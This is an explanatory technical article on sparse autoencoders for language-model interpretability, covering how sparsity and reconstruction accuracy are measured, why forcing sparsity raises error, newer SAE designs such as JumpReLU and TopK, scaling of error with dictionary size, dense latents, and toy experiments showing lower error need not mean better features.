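# Sparsity versus reconstruction in sparse autoencoders, and geometric constraints meant to ease the conflict

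## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how are its sparsity and accuracy measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those states into parts that a person can interpret. It takes in one internal state at a time, converts it into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state from that list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

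An SAE's list should have few non-zero entries, and the rebuilt state should match the original, but the match gets worse as the number of non-zero entries falls. Many researchers have tried to ease this conflict since 2023. One family of proposals adds geometric constraints to SAE training, such as rules about the angles between the directions the SAE learns. Whether a constraint helps depends on how sparsity and accuracy are measured, and the usual measures can lead to different conclusions.

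### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector for each token, called the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. These are activations of the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Researchers also train SAEs on the separate outputs of a layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token on its own.

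A single entry of an activation rarely has a single meaning; a neuron, for example, may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. The paper treats each feature as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small networks built for the purpose, but said they were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks.

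A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when features outnumber dimensions, as they do in superposition, some of their directions must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two dimensions. If the directions for red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. When only red is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the green direction gives −0.5, and a rule that sets negative readings to zero removes the error. When red and green are both present, the reading for red drops from 1 to 0.5, which the rule does not correct. Overlap therefore causes little error only while few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, similarly notes that a nonlinear decoder in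 the toy models can suppress interference when it is rare and small, though it also shrinks the values that should be kept.

SAEs therefore assume that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, and that for any one token nearly all the weights are zero. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so an SAE has to recover them from a large collection of activations. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and mathematicians and neuroscientists worked on it long before language models existed. The assumption may not hold for everything a model represents, since some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single line.

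### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with n entries, and let m be the number of latents, the hidden units of the SAE, with m much larger than n. The encoder turns the activation into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E is the encoder matrix, and each of its m rows is the direction that one latent detects. The vector b holds one offset per latent. The function σ makes most values zero. In the original design it is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is the code z, a vector of m latent values. D is the decoder matrix, and each of its m columns is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Together the columns form the dictionary. The vector c is a fixed offset. If only latents 7 and 4,012 are active for some token, with values 2.0 and 0.5, then the reconstruction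 is 2.0 times column 7, plus 0.5 times column 4,012, plus c.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls the SAE's hidden units "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the language model supposedly represents. Earlier papers had used "feature" for both.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small, averaged over many activations. The standard loss, in the form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give it, is

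L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent values, which are never negative, and λ sets the weight of that sum. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero. The columns of D must keep length 1 during training. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the SAE could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the latent values smaller, without making the code sparser. The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small, which is called shrinkage. Later designs avoid this by limiting or penalising the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values.

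In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on 5 billion tokens of educational web text, and aimed for 80 or 160 active latents per token. With 80 active, each token uses about half a percent of the smaller dictionary's latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,400 to about a million latents on Google's Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE.

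### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of non-zero latents per token. A lower L0 means a sparser code.

Accuracy has two kinds of measure. One kind compares the reconstruction with the activation itself. Mean squared error does this directly, as the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over tokens, but its size depends on how long the activations are, and Lieberum and colleagues note that their lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers. Explained variance removes the scale:

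explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over all tokens, and x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. Many papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained. Some divide the error by other quantities, so percentages from two papers may not be comparable. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the formula above for evaluation but trains on an error relative to the squared length of each activation, without subtracting the mean. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, without squaring either.

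Suppose an SAE receives four activations with two entries each: (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It rebuilds the first entry perfectly but always outputs zero for the second, so its squared error is 0 on each of the first two activations and 1 on each of the others. The mean squared error is 2/4 = 0.5. The mean activation is (0, 0), so the denominator of the explained variance is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 2/20, or 90%, even though the SAE has lost all the information in the second entry.

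The other kind of measure is based on the language model's behaviour. Researchers run the model on text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and let the remaining layers run on those, a procedure called splicing. The simplest score is the resulting increase in the model's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. Cunningham and colleagues report that splicing at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss.

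A rise of that size is hard to judge without knowing how bad things could get. The loss-recovered score supplies a worst case:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If H is 3.0, H* is 3.5 and H₀ is 8.0, the score is (3.5 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.9. Karvonen and colleagues use zeros as the baseline, while *SharedSAE* uses the mean activation, which usually disrupts the model less. If the loss with the mean activation were 5.5, the same SAE would score 0.8, even though it would still raise the loss by 0.5 nats. The increase in loss, H* − H, does not depend on the baseline, and Lieberum and colleagues made it their primary measure.

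### The sparsity-fidelity curve

The L0 and accuracy of a single SAE are not very informative, because a different λ would have changed both. Researchers therefore usually report a curve. They train several SAEs that have the same dictionary size and differ only in how strongly training favours sparsity, measure each on the same text, and plot each as a point with L0 on one axis and accuracy on the other. They keep the dictionary size fixed because a wider SAE reconstructs better at the same L0. Lieberum and colleagues varied λ and measured every SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Their plots show the increase in loss on the vertical axis, so a better SAE lies nearer the bottom left corner. This method takes a lot of compute because every point needs its own training run. Their release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity levels.

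To compare two training methods, researchers plot accuracy against sparsity for each and measure the gap between the curves. The vertical gap is the difference in accuracy at equal sparsity. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which fine-tunes existing SAEs with a different activation function, reports lower reconstruction error in all eight comparisons, with L0 within 2% of the original. The horizontal gap is the difference in sparsity at equal accuracy. *Tokenized SAEs* claims the same reconstruction with codes about 25% sparser. Both gaps can vary along the curves. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences between designs when L0 was below 100, with the original ReLU design performing worst, but most designs performed about equally well between 100 and 500. They advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 before claiming an improvement.

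Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy changed smoothly with sparsity as they varied the L1 penalty. If activations contained a typical number of features, say 50, accuracy might improve quickly until L0 reached 50 and slowly after that, leaving a bend in the curve. They took the lack of a bend as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments. One reason for caution is that the number of features could vary a great deal from token to token, and averaging over tokens would then smooth out a bend even if each token had a correct answer. More recent sweeps also show accuracy rising with L0. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which covers diffusion language models (models that produce text by filling in masked tokens over several passes), explained variance rises steadily as L0 grows,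 and deeper layers typically need a larger L0 to reach the same level.

Researchers still publish this curve. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report it in *Gemma Scope 2* for SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, and He and colleagues report it for Qwen3. The Qwen3 curve has only two values of L0 for each dictionary size and is averaged over all layers, which hides large differences between them. For the residual stream and the MLP outputs, the SAEs preserve the model's performance well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and gradually better after that. Oddly, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions.

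### Why the two kinds of accuracy can disagree

Explained variance accounts only for the size of an error. The damage to the model depends on whether later layers use the part of the activation that the SAE got wrong, so a small error in a direction they use can do more damage than a large error in a direction they don't.

The SAE's position in the model also matters. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly equal explained variance at all three positions in a layer, but splicing did more harm in the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs. They suggest this is because all information from earlier layers passes through the residual stream, while a single component adds only a small part of it, so even a large error in that part is proportionally small. In Qwen3, however, He and colleagues found that the attention SAEs did the most harm. The two suites place their attention SAEs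 at slightly different points (Lieberum and colleagues before the final linear step of the attention block, He and colleagues after it), and the models also differ, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

The two measures also gave different results when Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on a base model to its chat-tuned version. Loss increased almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but explained variance looked less favourable. They suspect that chat tuning adds features that take up variance but have little effect on the next token. A lower loss also does not always mean a more faithful reconstruction. In the shallow layers of one model in *DLM-Scope*, replacing the original activations with their reconstruction sometimes lowered the loss.

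*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures a further weakness of explained variance. Many language models produce extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few token positions, so a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score however poorly it reconstructs the rest. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The four-activation example above shows the same effect. Its first entry holds 90% of the variance, and the unexplained share of the remainder is ten times the unexplained share of the whole. In general, if the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, this factor is 1/(1 − w), where w is that direction's share of the variance.

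The size of the problem varies between models. For the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the factor is only about 2.1. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. A dominant direction may also explain why L0 made so little difference to explained variance in the Qwen3 suite, but this is a guess, because He and colleagues give no figures with such a direction removed. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error on everything else fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B at the same sparsity. Total explained variance could rise by at most 0.04 percentage points, because it started at 99.96%.

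## Why does forcing sparsity make reconstruction worse?

Forcing an SAE to use fewer latents makes reconstruction worse for three reasons. An L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that latent activations come out too small. Leaving latents out loses what they would have added to the reconstruction, which is truncation error. The encoder computes the code in a single pass and often misses the best code the dictionary allows, which is encoder error. Designs from 2024 largely removed shrinkage, but a good deal of error remained, and some of it may come from parts of the activation that aren't sparse.

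### Shrinkage

Suppose the dictionary is orthonormal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and suppose it has as many columns as the activation has dimensions. Let a = Dᵀx, so that aᵢ is the dot product of the activation with column i. The activation is then exactly the sum of the columns weighted by the aᵢ, and the squared distance between x and Dz equals the squared distance between a and z. With half the squared error plus λ times L1 as the loss, and no fixed offset,

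½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ = Σ [½(aᵢ − zᵢ)² + λzᵢ], where every zᵢ ≥ 0.

Each latent appears in only one term of the sum, so its best value does not depend on the others. The slope of that term with respect to zᵢ is zᵢ − aᵢ + λ, which is zero at zᵢ = aᵢ − λ. If aᵢ is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every allowed zᵢ and the best value is 0. Together the two cases give

zᵢ = max(aᵢ − λ, 0),

a rule known as soft thresholding. It removes every latent below λ and subtracts λ from every latent above it. (Without the factor ½ in the loss, the amount is λ/2.)

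With a = (4, 2, 0.5) and λ = 0.6, the best code is (3.4, 1.4, 0). Its squared error is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.97, out of a total squared length of 20.25. If the two large latents kept their true values of 4 and 2, the error would be only 0.25, so shrinkage causes about three quarters of the error. Stronger penalties increase the error further. Removing the latent with value 2 requires λ = 2, which also shrinks the largest latent from 4 to 2. The squared error is then 8.25, whereas keeping only the largest latent at its full value would give 4.25.

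The formula is not exact for a real SAE, because its columns overlap, but a similar conflict arises in the encoder. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose reading before the ReLU is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. The ReLU passes on these small positive readings as false detections. Lowering the latent's offset removes them, but also lowers every correct reading by the same amount.

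Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how much shrinkage worsens reconstruction. They ran trained encoders on activations, held the set of active latents fixed, and searched for the non-negative values that gave the lowest reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the new values were larger on average, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, the changes were smaller and not consistently up or down. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs. The test did not change the active latents or the decoder, so the rest of the gap must come from which latents the ReLU SAEs activated or from the dictionary they learned.

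### Truncation error

A sparse code loses the contribution of every latent it omits, even if the values it keeps are exact. With an orthonormal dictionary, the squared error of such a code is the sum of the squared coefficients aᵢ² over the omitted latents. Keeping the k largest coefficients minimizes this error, so the lowest possible error with k active latents is the sum of the squares of the remaining coefficients. For a = (4, 2, 0.5), it is 0.25 with two active latents and 4.25 with one.

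The reconstruction error for a given k therefore depends on how quickly the coefficients shrink, and a small k works well only when a few coefficients dominate. If each coefficient is half the one before (1, ½, ¼ and so on), three latents capture all but 1.6% of the squared length. If the coefficients shrink more slowly, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, ten latents miss 5.8% and twenty miss 3.0%, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. With 100 equal coefficients, three latents miss 97% of the squared length.

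An SAE's dictionary has more columns than the activation has dimensions, so its columns overlap. Errors along overlapping columns can reinforce each other or partly cancel, so their squares no longer simply add up. Truncation error then means the error of the best code with k active latents, and a larger dictionary can lower it. For example, if the dictionary has only the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), one active latent leaves half the squared length of the activation (1, 1) unexplained. With an added column along (1, 1), one latent reconstructs the activation perfectly. Adding columns can never raise the truncation error, because every old code is still available.

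Widening an SAE far enough makes its reconstruction accuracy meaningless. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could have one latent for every possible activation and reconstruct everything with k = 1, without revealing any structure.

### Encoder error

Even with a fixed dictionary, finding the best code is hard, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to pick 80 latents out of 16,384. Classical sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input, usually by repeatedly improving a first guess. An SAE encoder instead computes the code in one pass. This is called amortised inference, because the work of training is spread over all later inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return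 an optimal code for each activation.

The earlier example of three colours in a plane shows why a one-pass encoder is not expressive enough. Suppose at most two colours are present at once, with positive strengths. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, so we can recover the strengths exactly by finding which sector the activation lies in and solving two equations for the two colours whose directions border it.

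A linear map followed by a ReLU can't do this. If red alone is present with strength 1, the red reading must be 1 and the other two must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes them. The same holds for green. When both are present with strength 1, a linear map adds their separate readings. The red reading must still be 1, so green must contribute exactly zero to it. The same argument for every pair shows that each colour must give a reading of 1 on its own latent and 0 on the others. These readings, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), add up to (1, 1, 1). But the three colour directions add up to zero, so a linear map's readings for them must also add up to zero.

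If the encoder projects the activation onto each colour's direction, the red and green latents each get half their correct value when both colours are present, as before. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be, and its squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. This happens even though there is no L1 penalty and the dictionary contains a perfect code with two active latents.

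*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves the general result. Suppose N features share M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and up to K features can be present at once, with K at least 2. If M is at least K log(N/K) and the feature directions nearly preserve the lengths of sparse codes, then by the theory of compressed sensing, a good enough algorithm can recover the codes. For a linear encoder with a ReLU to recover them, the argument about pairs requires the N by N table of readings to have non-zero entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank must be N. But all readings pass through only M dimensions, so the rank can be at most M, and the encoder cannot recover every code.

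The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that a one-pass encoder must get some codes wrong, but not how many or by how much. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier work in which such encoders, starting close to the true dictionary, find the right active latents with high probability when codes come from a suitable random distribution. They see no conflict with the theorem, because an encoder can succeed on most codes and still fail on some. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much accuracy SAEs lose this way in practice.

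The first test used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. Each method's score was the correlation between the true codes and the ones it found. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, iterative sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the SAE. In a separate test that used the true codes as training targets, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. Its advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

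O'Neill and colleagues then trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. The ordinary SAE had a normalised error of 6.1% with an average of 35.7 active latents. The encoder with a hidden layer was both more accurate and sparser, with 5.5% error and 31.1 active latents. The iterative method had 7.0% error but used only about 18.6 active latents, counting values above 0.00001, so its result is not directly comparable. A common worry is that stronger encoders might detect things the language model does not use. Latents from the hidden-layer encoder scored higher on automatic interpretability tests, though O'Neill and colleagues say this result needs further investigation. Each encoder also learned its own dictionary, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from better dictionary directions.

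In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) took Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, kept their dictionaries fixed, and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit. This algorithm adds one latent at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. For each activation, they allowed it as many active latents as the original encoder had used. The fraction of variance unexplained fell by only 3 to 5%. Gradient pursuit does not always find the best code, so the error caused by the encoder could be larger. The dictionary was also trained with its one-pass encoder and may suit that encoder better than a stronger one. Researchers have since trained SAEs with matching-pursuit encoders, which also choose latents one at a time.

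### Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

Four designs from 2024 separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its value. This removes most or all of the shrinkage. Each still uses a linear map with a threshold or a ranking, so much of the encoder error remains. (A milder remedy keeps the L1 penalty but gives strong latents less weight in it.)

**Gated SAEs**, from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), compute two readings for each latent. If the gate reading is positive, the latent is active, and the magnitude reading then sets its value:

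z = step(W_gate x + b_gate) × ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

To save parameters, each row of W_mag is a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of W_gate. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate readings, so it does not directly affect the values that enter the reconstruction. The step function is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Because it is flat everywhere except at zero, the reconstruction error gives the gate no useful training signal. An extra loss term provides one by requiring the positive gate readings to reconstruct the activation too, through a frozen copy of the decoder.

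**JumpReLU SAEs** use one reading and a learned threshold θ for each latent. A reading above θ passes through unchanged, and a reading below it becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

With an orthonormal dictionary, leaving out a coefficient a adds a² to the error, while keeping it adds λ to the penalty. The total is therefore lowest when only coefficients with magnitude above √λ are kept. For a = (4, 2, 0.5), any λ between 0.25 and 4 gives the code (4, 2, 0). The error of 0.25 comes entirely from dropping the third coefficient, since the other two are not shrunk.

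This loss also gives no direct training signal for the threshold, because a very small change in θ usually has no effect for a given activation. Across many activations, however, raising the threshold turns off some latents. The training method estimates this effect from readings in a narrow window around θ. It raises the threshold when latents in the window reduce the error by less than λ on average, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more.

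**TopK SAEs** keep the k largest latent activations and set the rest to zero. Because k fixes the sparsity, training minimises only the reconstruction error, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Researchers can also compare SAEs at exactly the same L0. However, many latents can stop activating during training, or become "dead". Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents, which left a much smaller working dictionary and made reconstruction much worse. To reduce this, they initialised each encoder direction as a copy of the matching decoder direction and added a loss term in which dead latents try to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million.

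A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, whether its activation is simple or complicated. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to limit the average number per token.

**BatchTopK SAEs** limit the average number of active latents per token. For a batch of B tokens, they keep the B × k largest latent values in the whole batch. Suppose k = 2 and two tokens have the coefficients (4, 2, 1.5) and (3, 0.2, 0.1). TopK keeps two for each token and leaves a total squared error of 2.25 + 0.01 = 2.26. BatchTopK keeps 4, 3, 2 and 1.5, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. The average is still two, but the error falls to 0.05. After training, a fixed threshold normally replaces the comparison within the batch, so that a token's code does not depend on which other tokens are in the batch. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs can also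 vary the number of latents per token.

### How the designs compare

The most detailed early comparison, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, covered Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents at several levels of sparsity, on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens. They measured accuracy mainly by how much the model's loss increased when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, using 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

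At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more accurate than Gated SAEs and at least as accurate as TopK SAEs, often slightly more so. The paper calls them a "mild improvement" over existing methods. Five human raters judged 405 latents and found the three designs similarly interpretable. The comparison included no ReLU SAEs, so it doesn't measure how much the three designs improved on the original. Gao and colleagues tested ReLU SAEs too, on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, and found that the newer designs were clearly better. TopK was the best overall, although its reconstruction error was about the same as Gated's.

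Most designs performed similarly in Karvonen and colleagues' tests once L0 passed 100, so by 2025 the choice between the newer designs mattered less than these early papers suggested. Work on the activation function has continued, for example in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

Direct control of L0 remains a reason to use TopK. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies TopK to transcoders, which predict a model component's output instead of rebuilding its input, and lets the layers share one budget of active latents for each token. It notes that when only a penalty controls sparsity, as in an earlier set of JumpReLU transcoders, L0 changes with dictionary size, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. However, JumpReLU SAEs can avoid this problem if the penalty is on the distance from a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained some this way, and these ended up close to their targets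 with about the same accuracy.

### How error falls with dictionary size

If truncation were the main source of the remaining error, wider dictionaries should keep reducing it. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula to the fraction of variance unexplained:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

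Here n is the number of latents and the logarithms are natural. The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when k is larger. The second part depends on k but not on n, so it acts as a floor. These are the formula's predictions for two dictionary sizes:

| Active latents (k) | Number of latents (n) | Part that falls with n | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
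| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With 128 times as many latents, the first part falls by more than half, but the floor then makes up most of the total. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features, in the extreme case unstructured noise. The floor describes the range of dictionary sizes they trained and can't hold for every size, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activation.

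Other studies found similar rates of improvement. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on vectors representing abstracts of scientific papers. The error fell as n to the power −0.12 to −0.18, and faster for larger k, as in the GPT-4 formula. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the unexplained variance fell as the number of latents to the power −0.16 and as k to the power −0.13. With an exponent of −0.16, doubling the dictionary lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes a dictionary about 76 times as large. These fits have no floor, but the dictionaries in *Cross-Layer TopK* range only from about 8,000 to 33,000 latents, where a floor would be hard to detect.

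Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed k, larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and that error fell more slowly for these models as the SAEs grew. When they spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The damage looks much smaller when measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, which gives the same SAE a loss-recovered score of 98.2%.

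### The "dark matter" of SAEs

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error, which they call dark matter, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations so that Bx best predicts the error x − x̂, then tested it on the rest.

The linear map B will predict an SAE's error perfectly if the SAE always misses the same direction, because the error is then a fixed linear function of the activation. B will do much worse if the missed direction changes from token to token, depending on which latents are active. B predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, typically about half, and did worse for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. A linear function of the activation explained even more of the variance in the error's squared length, 70 to 95%. Larger and smaller SAEs did badly on mostly the same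 tokens.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error (the part that B can't predict) stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. Reconstruction improved only because the linear part shrank. The nonlinear part fell when L0 rose. In other layers, it also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were few SAEs to compare.

Several further tests suggest that the nonlinear part isn't simply a collection of features that larger SAEs would find:

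- New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and their latents were slightly less interpretable.
- Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit hardly changed the nonlinear part, although it lowered the total error a little. Encoder error of the kind this algorithm can fix is therefore not the main cause.
- The outputs of SAEs on the previous layer and on the attention and MLP components predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear part.

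Both parts also damage the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

Truncation may explain some of the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error. A sparse code drops the smallest latents, and this is a nonlinear operation because which latents are smallest varies from token to token. This would fit with the nonlinear part falling as L0 rises, but no experiment has separated truncation from other causes, such as features with curved shapes.

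Reconstructions from the Gemma Scope SAEs were also about 10% shorter than the activations, which may be a sign of remaining shrinkage, but truncation shortens reconstructions too. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, losing 19% of the squared length makes the reconstruction 10% shorter, even if every active latent has the right value. Engels and colleagues checked whether B was merely restoring the lost length. If it were, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activations, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

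### Dense latents

Part of the linear error could come from signals that are present on most tokens. An SAE can represent such a signal only with a dense latent, usually defined as one active on more than 10% of tokens. A dense latent uses up much more of any limit on L0 than a sparse one does. A latent active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, as much as 5,000 latents that are each active on one token in 10,000.

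Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs. These latents tended to be less interpretable, and made up fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000. They raise the possibility that Gated SAEs are already close to the best accuracy an SAE can reach without dense latents. If so, some of the advantage of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs comes from their dense latents, and penalizing those latents would make reconstruction worse. Many researchers had instead suspected that dense latents were a fault of training.

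In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the SAE or from the language model. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from all activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. This held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. It is good evidence that the activations contain something dense, since an SAE that produced dense latents by accident should have produced them again from any data.

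Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents with nearly opposite directions to represent a signal that can be positive or negative along a line. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair.

Sun and colleagues worked out what some of them do. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, which is information the model needs all the time. Others respond to nouns, verbs and other content words, or promote next tokens that start with a certain letter. One pair represents most of the activations' first principal component, the direction of largest variance. Changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size did not remove pairs of this kind.

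But they explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the others may be noisy mixtures of many sparse features, and even where a dense subspace is real, its individual latents may not align with the signals the model uses. Sun et al. and Engels et al. both suggest giving SAEs a separate component for dense signals, so that these don't compete with sparse features for a limited number of active latents.

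## Does lower reconstruction error mean the features are better?

Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show that at equal L0 the SAE with the lower error does not always have the better features. They also show that changing L0, even among low values, can change what the latents mean as well as the balance between sparsity and accuracy. Both results contradict what researchers usually assume when they compare SAEs on the sparsity-fidelity curve. An SAE can lower its error by mixing several features into one latent, and it can make its code sparser by keeping a general latent inactive whenever a more specific one is active.

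### A toy model in which the correct dictionary loses

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created 50 artificial features, which are mutually perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of the features present. The probability that a feature is present falls linearly from 0.345 for the most common to 0.05 for the rarest. A random correlation matrix makes some pairs of features appear together more often than chance and others less often. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that about 11 features are present at once, although the listed probabilities imply an average of 9.9.

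They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on 15 million of these activations, each with a different L0. They also built a "ground-truth" SAE by hand, with the 50 true features as its encoder and decoder directions. At L0 = 11, the trained SAE recovered all the features exactly. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the ground-truth SAE, limited to the same L0, had 4.88. The trained SAEs had lower error whenever L0 was below 11, even when their latents bore little resemblance to any true feature, so judging by the sparsity-reconstruction curve alone would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

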